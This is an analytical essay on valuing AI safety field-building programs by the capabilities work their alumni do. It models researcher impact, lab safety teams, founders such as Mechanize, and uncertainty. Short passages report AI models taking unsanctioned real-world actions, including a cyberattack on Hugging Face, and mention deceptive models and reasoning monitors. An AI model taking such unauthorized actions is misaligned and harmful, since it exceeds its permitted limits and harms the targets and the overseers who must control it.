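| 0 (compute is the only limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 1 (researchers are the only limit) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

An evaluator with no strong view could set *w* at 0.04 for an average capabilities researcher, with a low case of 0.005 and a high case of 0.2. The high case keeps *e* at 0.4 and *K* at 10,000 but sets the value of a year's delay at 5,000 safety-years. A *w* of 1 or more needs a further reason, such as a much higher value for delay.

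### When AI does much of the research

Most of these estimates describe research done mainly by people, but AI is quickly taking on more of that work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

AI has sped up Anthropic's research less than the share of code it writes might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers a risk report in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and internal systems. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. If AI had cut the time for some stages of research to nothing and research still wasn't twice as fast, the other stages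 must have taken more than half of the original time.

How automation affects *w* depends on what people do in those remaining stages. If AI systems and people do interchangeable work, each person does a smaller share of the total. If 10,000 people do 74% of the work, the effective workforce is about 13,500, and *w* falls from 0.04 to 0.03. If they do only 10%, the effective workforce is 100,000, and *w* falls to 0.004.

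If people instead do work that AI can't do, they may become more important. Suppose a research project requires choosing an experiment and programming it. Once AI can do the programming almost instantly, the speed of research depends on how quickly people choose experiments. An extra person who is good at that could then speed up progress almost in proportion, so *e* would approach 1 and *w* would rise to 0.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could keep *e* low even when people are scarce.

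AI can also do safety research. If it did 90% of both kinds of research, the total would be equivalent to 100,000 capabilities researchers and 10,000 safety researchers. An extra person would then bring advanced AI forward by a tenth as much time as before, but each year lost would have contained ten times as much safety research. The two changes cancel, so *w* remains at 0.04.

| Situation | *e* | Effective safety researchers | Effective capabilities researchers | *w* |
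|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the research | 0.4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.04 |
| AI does 26% of capabilities research | 0.4 | 1,000 | 13,500 | 0.03 |
| AI does 90% of capabilities research | 0.4 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.004 |
| AI does 90% of both kinds | 0.4 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.04 |
| People are the only limit on capabilities research | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| The same, with safety researchers ten times as productive | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
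| Compute is the only limit | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |

Capabilities research may be easier to automate than safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and it is easier to check whether a model trains faster than whether it would behave well in a new situation. If AI takes over capabilities research first, *w* falls in the interchangeable-work case. The last row would apply if human researchers no longer affected the pace of research at all, as in the scenario The Decoder describes, where compute alone limits it.

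That scenario may still be some way off. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%. They based it on Anthropic engineers' claim that Claude made them four times as productive, a claim Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. But they expect the true figure to be rising. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

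Faster progress later doesn't necessarily make today's capabilities work more harmful. If future progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, work that puts the field 21 minutes ahead today brings every later milestone forward by 21 minutes, even if AI research then accelerates. If the acceleration comes from outside, for example because new chip factories open on a fixed date, the lead shrinks. It falls to about four minutes once progress is five times as fast, because the field can then make the same progress in a fifth of the time.

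For a valuation that covers whole careers, it makes sense to set *w* separately for each period. Suppose an alumna does capabilities work for six years. If *w* is 0.04 for the first three and 0.004 for the last three, the total deduction is 0.13 safety-years. A constant *w* of 0.04 would give 0.24. An evaluator who varies *w* over time should also ask whether AI will change the value of a human safety-year over the same period.

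### When an alumnus is far above average

The 0.04 figure is for an average researcher, but a few people may contribute far more. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who "can command extraordinary compensation" and often move between the leading labs. If pay measured a person's effect on AI progress, someone earning $35 million a year would have 100 times the effect of a junior engineer earning $350,000.

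Pay is an unreliable measure of how much someone speeds up AI progress, though. A lab will pay to gain an advantage by hiring a star from a rival, even if the field as a whole moves no faster. High pay is better evidence that labs think a few people matter a great deal than it is of how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of them.

Total progress also limits how many people can be far above average. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers produce half of the progress that comes from researchers. Each contributes 50 times the average, so their *w* is 2. The other 9,900 each contribute about half the average, so their *w* is about 0.02. Someone with a *w* of 8 would have to contribute 200 times the average, and at most 50 people could do that, even if everyone else contributed nothing.

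A single person can therefore change the result for a program like MATS, which has about 45 capabilities alumni. If all 45 are in the lower group, their average *w* is 0.02, but if one is in the top 1%, the average rises to 0.064. Selective programs may be more likely than the field as a whole to produce such people, because they choose applicants for research ability. This applies to their safety alumni too, so an evaluator who raises *w* for an exceptional capabilities researcher should also give extra credit for an exceptional safety researcher.

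A discovery can matter even more than a person's usual output. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train the next model at half the cost. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, a doubling of efficiency is worth about three months of progress. If nobody else would have found it, 1,000 safety researchers lose about 270 safety-years. If another lab was a few weeks from the same discovery, the loss could be close to zero. If an alumnus has made a known breakthrough, the evaluator should ask specialists how soon someone else would have made it, instead of multiplying a standard *w* by the person's ability. Company founders also need a separate estimate, because they affect how many other people work on capabilities.

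## Deciding whether the work does harm, and how sure to be

The values of *w* in the last section all assumed that capabilities work does harm. Well-informed people, including some at the labs, disagree about this, and some think it does enough good to make *w* negative. 80,000 Hours still gives its advice on lab jobs under the heading "it's complicated", two years after its last major update. Todd, a co-founder, said the same in May 2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*.

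### Less time to prepare

80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs, including those in sales, HR and communications, mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer, leaving everyone else less time to reduce the risks. It calls this simple argument "very powerful". Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI progress until someone has figured out how to build powerful systems safely, though it allows exceptions.

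The argument applies to some alumni more than others. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models speeds up progress the most, and that fine-tuning a finished model or building products with it matters less. Product work can still speed up progress indirectly, because good products attract investment that pays for the next model.

Supporters of delay have plans for the extra time. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project proposed putting off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is to slow research, make labs disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries, so that the world is ready for superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) that a delay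 of at least a few years would probably be better even for people who care only about themselves, because researchers would understand safety better by then.

Jacob Coxon quit over the same concern. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Giving up that equity makes him more credible than someone with a stake in the company. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was predicting that competition would force it to cut corners later.

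The main counterargument is that slower progress now could mean faster progress later. If the world keeps making more chips while research slows, a better training method that arrives late will have far more computing power to run on, and capabilities could jump. People would then have less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to study. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, doubts that chip supply is independent of the labs' progress. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) points out that the labs were buying chips to the point of shortage, which gives Nvidia a reason to make more. If chip orders fell whenever research slowed, that would support Ellen's view.

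In the earlier lost-time estimate, one capabilities-year brought advanced AI forward by about 21 minutes. Suppose it also makes the final stage before advanced AI 10 minutes longer, so that the earlier stages lose 31 minutes. The work then does good on balance if a minute in the final stage is worth more than 3.1 minutes in the earlier stages. That could be true if safety research depends heavily on having nearly dangerous models to study. But the final stage may not get longer at all, in which case all 21 minutes are a loss.

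### Doing good from inside a lab

An alumnus on a pretraining team might do some good by influencing colleagues. One commenter on Ellen's post argued that worried people should probably take capabilities jobs at the major labs, because otherwise someone who isn't worried would do the work about as well. A warning is harder for colleagues to dismiss when it comes from an engineer who builds the models than from the safety team, whose job is to give warnings. Engineers may also see developments that the safety team doesn't.

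There is some evidence that lab employees can have this kind of influence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns and partly to investigate unauthorized actions by their models. But OpenAI also started training a much more powerful model on August 28. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives a smaller example, in which OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments.

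Todd doubts that most people can do this. Employees who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and those who stay become more like their colleagues. The commenter's claim that someone else would do the job about as well is also doubtful. 80,000 Hours argues that a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent.

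Alumni can also do good by moving to safety work later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that the skills and connections a person gains in capabilities work could help safety much more than one extra researcher speeds up capabilities, because that field is so large. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it outright.

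At a *w* of 0.1, three years of capabilities work subtract 0.3 safety-years. A 10% chance that the experience leads to three extra years of safety work is enough to offset that. An evaluator who tracks whole careers already includes those later years in the safety total, so using them to lower *w* as well would count them twice.

80,000 Hours names two former OpenAI employees who went on to influential work elsewhere: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both had worked on governance or policy, so they are weak evidence about people on pretraining teams. Coxon is a better example. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days and led two senior Anthropic researchers to confirm some of what he said. The post may have done more good than his three years of research did harm, but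 one resignation is little evidence about the average capabilities alumnus. An evaluator could learn more by following capabilities alumni for five years, counting how many move to safety or change an important decision, and comparing them with colleagues who never attended a safety program.

Alumni might also do good by helping a more careful developer stay ahead. 80,000 Hours points to Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a framework for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. It seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks within about a year. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, mainly because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting industry norms and sharing evidence of danger. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and is wary of any argument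 that relies on Anthropic making crippling commercial sacrifices.

Carlsmith also argues that a person can do good at a harmful company if their own work pushes in a different direction. This is a better defense for a safety researcher than for a pretraining engineer, who mostly helps the company do more of what it already does.

Coxon thinks that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Ellen makes a similar point about all three leading labs, where employees at each can use this argument to justify competing with the other two. Even if one lab is more careful, the argument justifies a negative *w* only for alumni who work there. If four of ten capabilities alumni work at the careful lab, with a *w* of −0.1, and six work at its rivals, with a *w* of 0.1, a year of work by all ten still does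 a net harm of 0.2 safety-years.

Todd suggests judging a company by specific decisions, such as whether it kept a commitment when doing so was hard. It would also help to know whether rivals copied its safeguards or just tried to keep up with its models. Todd adds that people should question their motives when they conclude the best thing they can do is work for a famous company that pays very well.

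### Faster progress as a good thing

Some people want advanced AI to arrive sooner. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects it to bring billions of living people faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments. In the post, Barnett also argues against the view that preventing human extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, which dates back to an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

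Bostrom (2026) has since made a case for speed himself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Bostrom finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of people who already exist.

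The simplest version of the calculation compares years of life. Suppose people have 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 if it arrived and went well. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, so they should accept a 97% chance of death. One critic pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find morally reprehensible.

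Bostrom warns that the paper leaves out other important factors, and that he set aside a planned analysis of how to minimize existential risk. Even within the paper, he doesn't always favor speed. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across all areas, and then pausing briefly before full deployment. An evaluator who accepts this should use a negative *w* for capabilities work before the pause and a positive *w* for work that shortens the pause.

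Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, thinks the founders' decision to start Mechanize follows from their beliefs, but he thinks those beliefs are wrong. The founders expect AGI to be fairly distant and its problems to be remarkably easy, and they don't think faster development makes those problems harder.

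New evidence could settle some of this. Lab executives say more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, though Nolan notes that the consequences can be worse when they don't. If serious incidents became rarer as models improved, the case for speed would be stronger. The 2026 record so far suggests otherwise, because models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

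But a donor can't work out from evidence how much to value earlier medicines compared with a lower risk of extinction. Calculating a separate result for each goal makes more sense than averaging the results, because the average might not match what any donor wants. A donor who funds field-building only to reduce catastrophic risk should leave out the medical benefits. A donor who counts those benefits for capabilities work should also count them for safety work, which can help bring useful products to market.

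### Safety teams inside the labs

So far, every safety job has counted as a full safety-year, even at a frontier lab. People also disagree about whether these jobs do more good than harm.

Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind and admits to being biased, thinks it is reasonable for MATS fellows to join the labs' alignment teams but agrees that joining a capabilities team would be bad. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said that people at large companies are busy and miss opportunities, and that often nobody objects to a safety measure but nobody makes it happen either. Nanda had previously assumed that a company would already be doing anything that made it money and would block anything that didn't. Nanda said a safety team can help by testing a technique, showing that it has few side effects and handing over finished code, which makes it much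 easier for managers to say yes.

Nanda expects a lab without a safety team to wait until a problem appears and then fix it in a hurry, usually by training the model on more examples of good behavior. This often works, but he doubts it would work for a model that deceives people. He wants the labs to have other methods ready, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Ellen thinks that technical safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good, and gives four reasons:

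- Safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers make the models larger and connect them to more things.
- Their methods help the lab sell its products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas.
- Under competitive pressure, managers can move them to work they never signed up for.
- A visible safety team helps the lab recruit idealistic researchers and win over politicians and customers.

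80,000 Hours disagreed in the same discussion, replying that even non-safety roles at the labs could be the best career step for some of its readers. Ellen objected that many people who use its job board never read its warnings, and that the non-safety roles help the labs grow commercially. Ellen also wanted advisers to stop recommending lab jobs altogether, because a whole community refusing them would send a message that one person refusing can't. 80,000 Hours later narrowed its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, after losing confidence that the company would put safety first.

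Ellen's second reason is the easiest to quantify. The researcher who guessed that 10% more capabilities workers would speed up progress by 3% also guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored its side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. At 1%, a year's work by 1,000 safety researchers would bring advanced AI forward by 0.01 years. That harm equals 10 safety-years if a one-year delay is worth 1,000 safety-years, or 50 if it is worth 5,000. The harm would exceed the 1,000 safety-years of research only if a one-year delay were worth more than 100,000.

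Speeding up capabilities progress is probably not enough on its own to make safety work harmful. Nanda goes further and thinks that safety research with no effect on capabilities is probably bad research, because the purpose of safety research is to make models do what people want. Nanda suggests asking whether the work advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has a different objection. In a discussion with Kidd, he said that safety researchers have produced useful evidence about how hard AI is to align, but that sending so many of them to the labs has greatly set this work back because it has put pressure on large numbers of people to understate the risks. Habryka also doubts that applied safety work has achieved much. He thinks the Chinese model Kimi K2, if scaled up to superintelligence, is about as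 likely to be safe as anything Anthropic is building. Kidd thought Anthropic's safety work does have value and wanted more people to do safety work, both there and at Kimi's developer.

Some senior lab researchers are now very open about the risks. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Neither seems to be understating the risk. But they may be unusual, and people who feel pressure to keep quiet are less likely to post.

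Other accounts suggest some pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until February 2026, wrote in a farewell letter that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*). Sharma saw the same difficulty in himself and in society more broadly, and the quoted passage isn't specifically about playing down risks. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, but acknowledges that informal pressure and the company equity he decided to accept could still affect what he says.

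We could test Habryka's claim by comparing the same researchers' stated estimates of the risks before they join a lab, while they work there and after they leave. If the estimates fall when they join and rise again when they leave, Habryka is probably right. If the estimates stay about the same, or if labs delay releases because of what their safety teams find, that would favor Nanda.

When someone with good alternatives joins a lab, the field also loses whatever they would have done outside it. In 2025, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini chose a year of safety and security work at Anthropic over two other options. One was starting a security nonprofit, for which he already had several potential funders. He says in *Career update* that the decision took months.

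For many programs, this dispute affects the result more than the sign of *w* does. The hypothetical program with 100 alumni had 50 safety jobs outside the labs, 12 on lab safety teams and 11 capabilities jobs, after splitting ten mixed roles half and half. Let *v* be the value of one year on a lab safety team, in ordinary safety-years. If the safety half of the mixed roles keeps its full value, the program's net value for one year is

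50 + 5 + 12*v* − 11*w*.

| One year on a lab safety team | *v* | Net value if *w* = 0.1 | Net value if *w* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a year elsewhere | 1 | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| No effect on balance | 0 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| Cancels a year of safety work elsewhere | −1 | 41.9 | 44.1 |

Changing the sign of *w* moves the result by 2.2 safety-years, while changing the sign of *v* moves it by 24. Evaluators therefore have more reason to question whether every lab safety job should count as 1 than to debate how to count capabilities jobs.

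### Putting a probability on harm

An evaluator who finds the case for delay fairly convincing, but takes the other arguments seriously, might put the chance that capabilities work does harm at 70%. Suppose *w* is 0.1 if it does harm and −0.1 if it does good. The mean is

(0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × −0.1) = 0.04.

This happens to equal the central estimate in the last section, but that was an estimate of the size of the harm, assuming the work was certainly harmful.

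For ten capabilities alumni who each work one year, the expected deduction is 0.4 safety-years. How far the true figure might be from 0.4 depends on whether all ten have the same *w*. For one alumnus, the standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, is about 0.092. If a single fact about the world determines the sign of *w* for all ten, the total deduction has a 70% chance of being 1 and a 30% chance of being −1, and its standard deviation is ten times as large, about 0.92.

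If the sign is instead independent for each person, some of the ten do harm and others good, so much of the uncertainty cancels out. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of people, so for ten people it is √10 × 0.092 = 0.29. The chance that the group does good overall falls from 30% to about 5%.

| Capabilities alumni | Expected deduction | Standard deviation (shared) | Standard deviation (independent) | Chance the group does good (shared) | Chance the group does good (independent) |
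|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 30% | 5% |
| 100 | 4 | 9.2 | 0.92 | 30% | 0.001% |

An evaluator could be almost certain that a group of 100 alumni does harm if whether each one's work does harm or good is independent of the others. But if the work does harm for all of them or good for all of them, the evaluator knows no more about which it is than they would with one alumnus.

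The shared version is closer to the truth, because most of the disagreement is about facts that are the same for every alumnus. Todd thinks much of the dispute over lab jobs is about how likely an existential catastrophe is. People who think one is very likely and that alignment research is unlikely to work tend to want an indefinite pause, while those who think humanity will probably avoid one tend to be much keener on working at the labs. Whether chip supply would keep growing during a slowdown is also the same for every alumnus. If delay turns out to be bad, it is bad in all ten calculations.

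Some of the uncertainty does differ between people. One alumnus may persuade a manager to delay a release, while another never mentions safety at work. Alumni at the same lab also share whatever is true of that lab. An evaluator can allow for all this with a correlation, *r*, between any two alumni's values of *w*, where 0 means independent and 1 means fully shared. For *n* alumni,

standard deviation of the total = 0.092 × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*).

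At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total for ten alumni is 0.68. However large the group, the standard deviation of the average *w* never falls below 0.065, which is more than the mean of 0.04. Funding more programs doesn't lower that minimum, because the value of their alumni's capabilities work depends on the same facts.

In a simulation, the evaluator should draw the shared sign once per run and use it for every alumnus, then add the individual differences. An easy mistake is to put a separate random draw in each person's row of a spreadsheet, which makes the result look much more certain than it should.

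Evidence about those shared facts can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the labs agree to a coordinated slowdown, largely because their own engineers demanded it. The evaluator thinks this was twice as likely if capabilities alumni do good on balance as if they do harm. The odds of harm then fall from 7:3 to 7:6, which lowers the probability of harm from 70% to about 54%. The mean *w* drops from 0.04 to 0.008, and the expected deduction for ten alumni falls from 0.4 to 0.08.

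### What entering zero assumes

Setting *w* to zero assumes that the expected harm and the expected good cancel exactly, so not knowing the sign of *w* isn't enough to justify it. If *w* is either 0.1 or −0.1, they cancel only if the chance of harm is 50%. Someone who thinks harm is more likely than not can enter zero only by assuming that the possible good is larger than the possible harm.

If the two sizes differ, the probabilities have to make up for it. For a harm of size *h* and a benefit of size *g*, the mean is zero only if

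probability of harm = *g* / (*g* + *h*).

Suppose *w* is 0.2 if the work does harm and −0.05 if it does good. An evaluator would have to put the chance of harm at only 20% to justify setting *w* to zero. At 50%, the mean of *w* is 0.075.

Entering zero also hides the uncertainty. If capabilities work has a 50% chance of doing harm and a 50% chance of doing good, and the effect is 0.1 per person either way, the expected deduction for ten alumni is zero, but the true deduction is either 1 or −1. A reader who sees only the zero can't tell this uncertainty from a finding that capabilities work has no effect.

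A small chance of serious harm can matter more than whether *w* is positive or negative. Suppose the evaluator gives a *w* of 0.1 a probability of 65%, a *w* of −0.1 a probability of 30%, and a *w* of 8 the remaining 5%. The mean is 0.435, more than ten times the original 0.04, although the chance that the work does good is still 30%. Nearly all of the expected deduction comes from the 5% chance that *w* is 8, so an evaluator who enters zero has also ruled out that value or assumed that an equally large benefit offsets it.

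## Counting founders and other rare, very large outcomes

A single unusual alumnus can matter as much as a small chance of a very high *w*. Suppose 999 alumni in capabilities jobs each cancel a tenth of a safety career, and one more founds a company that cancels 1,000 safety careers. The median alumnus cancels 0.1 safety careers and the average is 1.1, so an evaluator who multiplied the median by the number of alumni would miss 91% of the harm. A random survey of 72 of the 1,000 would have only a 7% chance of including the founder.

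The exchange rates from MATS and Kidd are for median researchers, so they leave founders out. A founder can hire hundreds of people, sell to several labs and provoke competitors into spending more. Most of the people a founder hires might have worked in AI anyway, but the company could still change how fast the field moves.

### Whether field-building helped create the labs

The largest harm attributed to field-building is that it helped create the frontier labs. In the March 2026 discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter argued that, "loosely construed", DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from efforts to build a field around existential risk. The commenter wasn't sure that the labs should count, but wrote that if they do, this work "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

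There is good evidence that fear of AI helped motivate the founders and backers. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* summarizes a New York Times history reporting that many backers of the three labs feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. VentureBeat notes that Elon Musk, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, helped found OpenAI in 2015. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the "doomer" canon of writing about how AI could destroy humanity inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and said they would put safety first. Prominent people in the safety community encouraged engineers to apply there, and wealthy allies invested.

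It is harder to tell whether the labs would have existed without that fear. In another forum argument, one person claimed that without ideas popularized by people like Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, OpenAI "probably doesn't happen", and also that the ideas made its founding over 50% more likely. These claims imply different shares of blame. Raising the chance from 40% to 60% would make the founding 50% more likely, but someone would have founded OpenAI anyway in two cases out of three, so the ideas' share of the blame would be a third. If OpenAI probably wouldn't have happened without them, their share is more than half.

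henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, compares the early warnings about AI with the physicist Leo Szilard's discovery that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first withheld the findings and urged colleagues to do the same, and pushed for an American bomb only once Germany seemed to be building one. With AI, henryaj doubts that there was a comparable rival already spending millions.

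Even if the warnings did create the labs, they came from books and essays, not training programs. MATS ran its first cohort in the winter of 2021–22, when all three labs already existed, so it can't have caused their founding. Grants are also different from training programs. In the discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one participant said that Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI mainly to get a board seat and build a relationship. The main harm this person could imagine was that the grant looked like an endorsement and drew people from effective altruism into jobs there, though they guessed that this had been good on balance. An evaluator should count that grant when judging Open Philanthropy's whole record, but not when valuing a fellowship.

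### How far the replies go

Habryka found it "pretty plausible", but not obvious, that the field's record is strongly negative. He replied that if you count costs broadly enough to include all the labs, you have to count benefits just as broadly. The benefits he listed included a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and a body of thought that people now draw on when deciding what to do. He thought these might outweigh the harm from acceleration.

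Bergal, who posts as abergal, gave a similar reply with more confidence. Bergal thinks the world would be facing the risks "more blindly" without the wider movement, and doubts that a later start for the labs would have given society much time that it would have used well.

They are right that both sides of the account have to cover the same things. But this doesn't tell us which side is larger, and the answer depends on how much sooner the labs made advanced AI arrive. If the safety field grew steadily from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, it did about 2,800 years of work over those four years. The acceleration that would cancel all of it depends on the value of a one-year delay:

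| Value of a one-year delay, in safety-years | Acceleration that cancels 2,800 safety-years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 years |
| 5,000 | 7 months |
| 25,000 | 6 weeks |

Someone who thinks the labs brought advanced AI forward by two years, and who values each year at 5,000 safety-years, would need another 7,200 safety-years of benefit to break even. Future safety research and the public understanding that Habryka describes could supply some of that. But some of the 2,800 safety-years would have happened without any field-building, since 80,000 Hours attributes part of the growth to the models themselves.

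Bergal's other reply is that so much money and interest from outside the movement now goes into AI that new recruits should speed it up much less than the early ones did. This is convincing for ordinary employees. By the earlier lost-time formula, each year of work by one extra person brings advanced AI forward by about a day and a half in a field of 100 capabilities researchers, but by only 21 minutes in a field of 10,000.

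The reply that investment makes one more employee less important is weaker for founders, because the same investment lets a founder hire a large team within months. That investment also funds competitors, so the harm a founder does depends on whether someone else would have built much the same company.

Habryka's main complaint is that some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His short test is where a program sends people. The bad kind mostly puts them in places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the good kind puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. If he is right, two programs with equal numbers of safety alumni could have very different chances of producing a harmful founder, so an evaluator shouldn't use the same odds for both.

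### Mechanize and the market for training environments

The labs are old cases, and the late 2025 discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* is a good starting point for newer ones. Kidd argued that the field should give founders more status and make it easier to start organizations, because good founders multiply what other people can do. Kidd acknowledged a conflict of interest as a founder.

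Habryka suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by the founders of Mechanize. He expected that young people encouraged to start something would typically end up selling "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments to big labs. He guessed that this makes things worse, but he wasn't confident.

Kidd's main examples were organizations such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and GovAI. Kidd knew of only two startups that had come out of AI safety and sold training environments or data, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations promoting safety. Kidd was sure, though, that there were other startups that detracted from safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments and data had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would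 appear within one to two years.

With two harmful startups and 150 safety organizations, the average startup would have to do as much harm as 75 average safety organizations do good to bring the net total to zero. But counting organizations has the same weakness as counting alumni, because one of the two startups could matter far more than the other.

Three former Epoch AI researchers started Mechanize in April 2025. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, described its goal as "to fully automate work" in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August 2026, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of its staff and license its technology. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing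 Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, where they mainly work on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final fine-tuning.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists Epoch AI among organizations doing AI safety work, so a pipeline count taken in early 2025, just before Mechanize started, could have included its three founders as successes. That count would not show whether any particular program was responsible for them. Kidd described the company as having "spawned via AI safety", which could be true even if no course or fellowship changed what the founders did.

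The deal's price, like a star researcher's pay, is a poor measure of harm. Sina reports that some recent Google models had done badly at coding, Mechanize's specialty, so the deal may mostly help Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Labs can also buy environments from other companies, which if anything makes Mechanize look more replaceable. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune had raised $43 million to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practice the jobs of accountants and customer support staff. In July, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) covered a $40 million round that included money from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These rounds show that the market Habryka described is growing. But neither company has an apparent link to AI safety programs, so they don't count towards his prediction, which was about startups from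 the safety community.

### A founder in the worked example

A program has 100 alumni, of whom 80 have careers in safety and 10 have careers in capabilities. With *w* at 0.1, its net value is

80 − (10 × 0.1) = 79 safety careers.

Suppose each alumnus also has a 1 in 500 chance of founding a harmful company. The program will then produce 0.2 such companies on average. If each company cancels out the value of *H* safety careers, the program's net value is 79 − 0.2*H* safety careers, which is negative when *H* is more than 395.

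To judge whether 395 is a lot, suppose a safety career lasts ten years. The company then has to do 3,950 safety-years of harm. If a one-year delay is worth 5,000 safety-years, the company would have to bring advanced AI forward by about nine and a half months. If a one-year delay is worth 25,000 safety-years, eight weeks would be enough.

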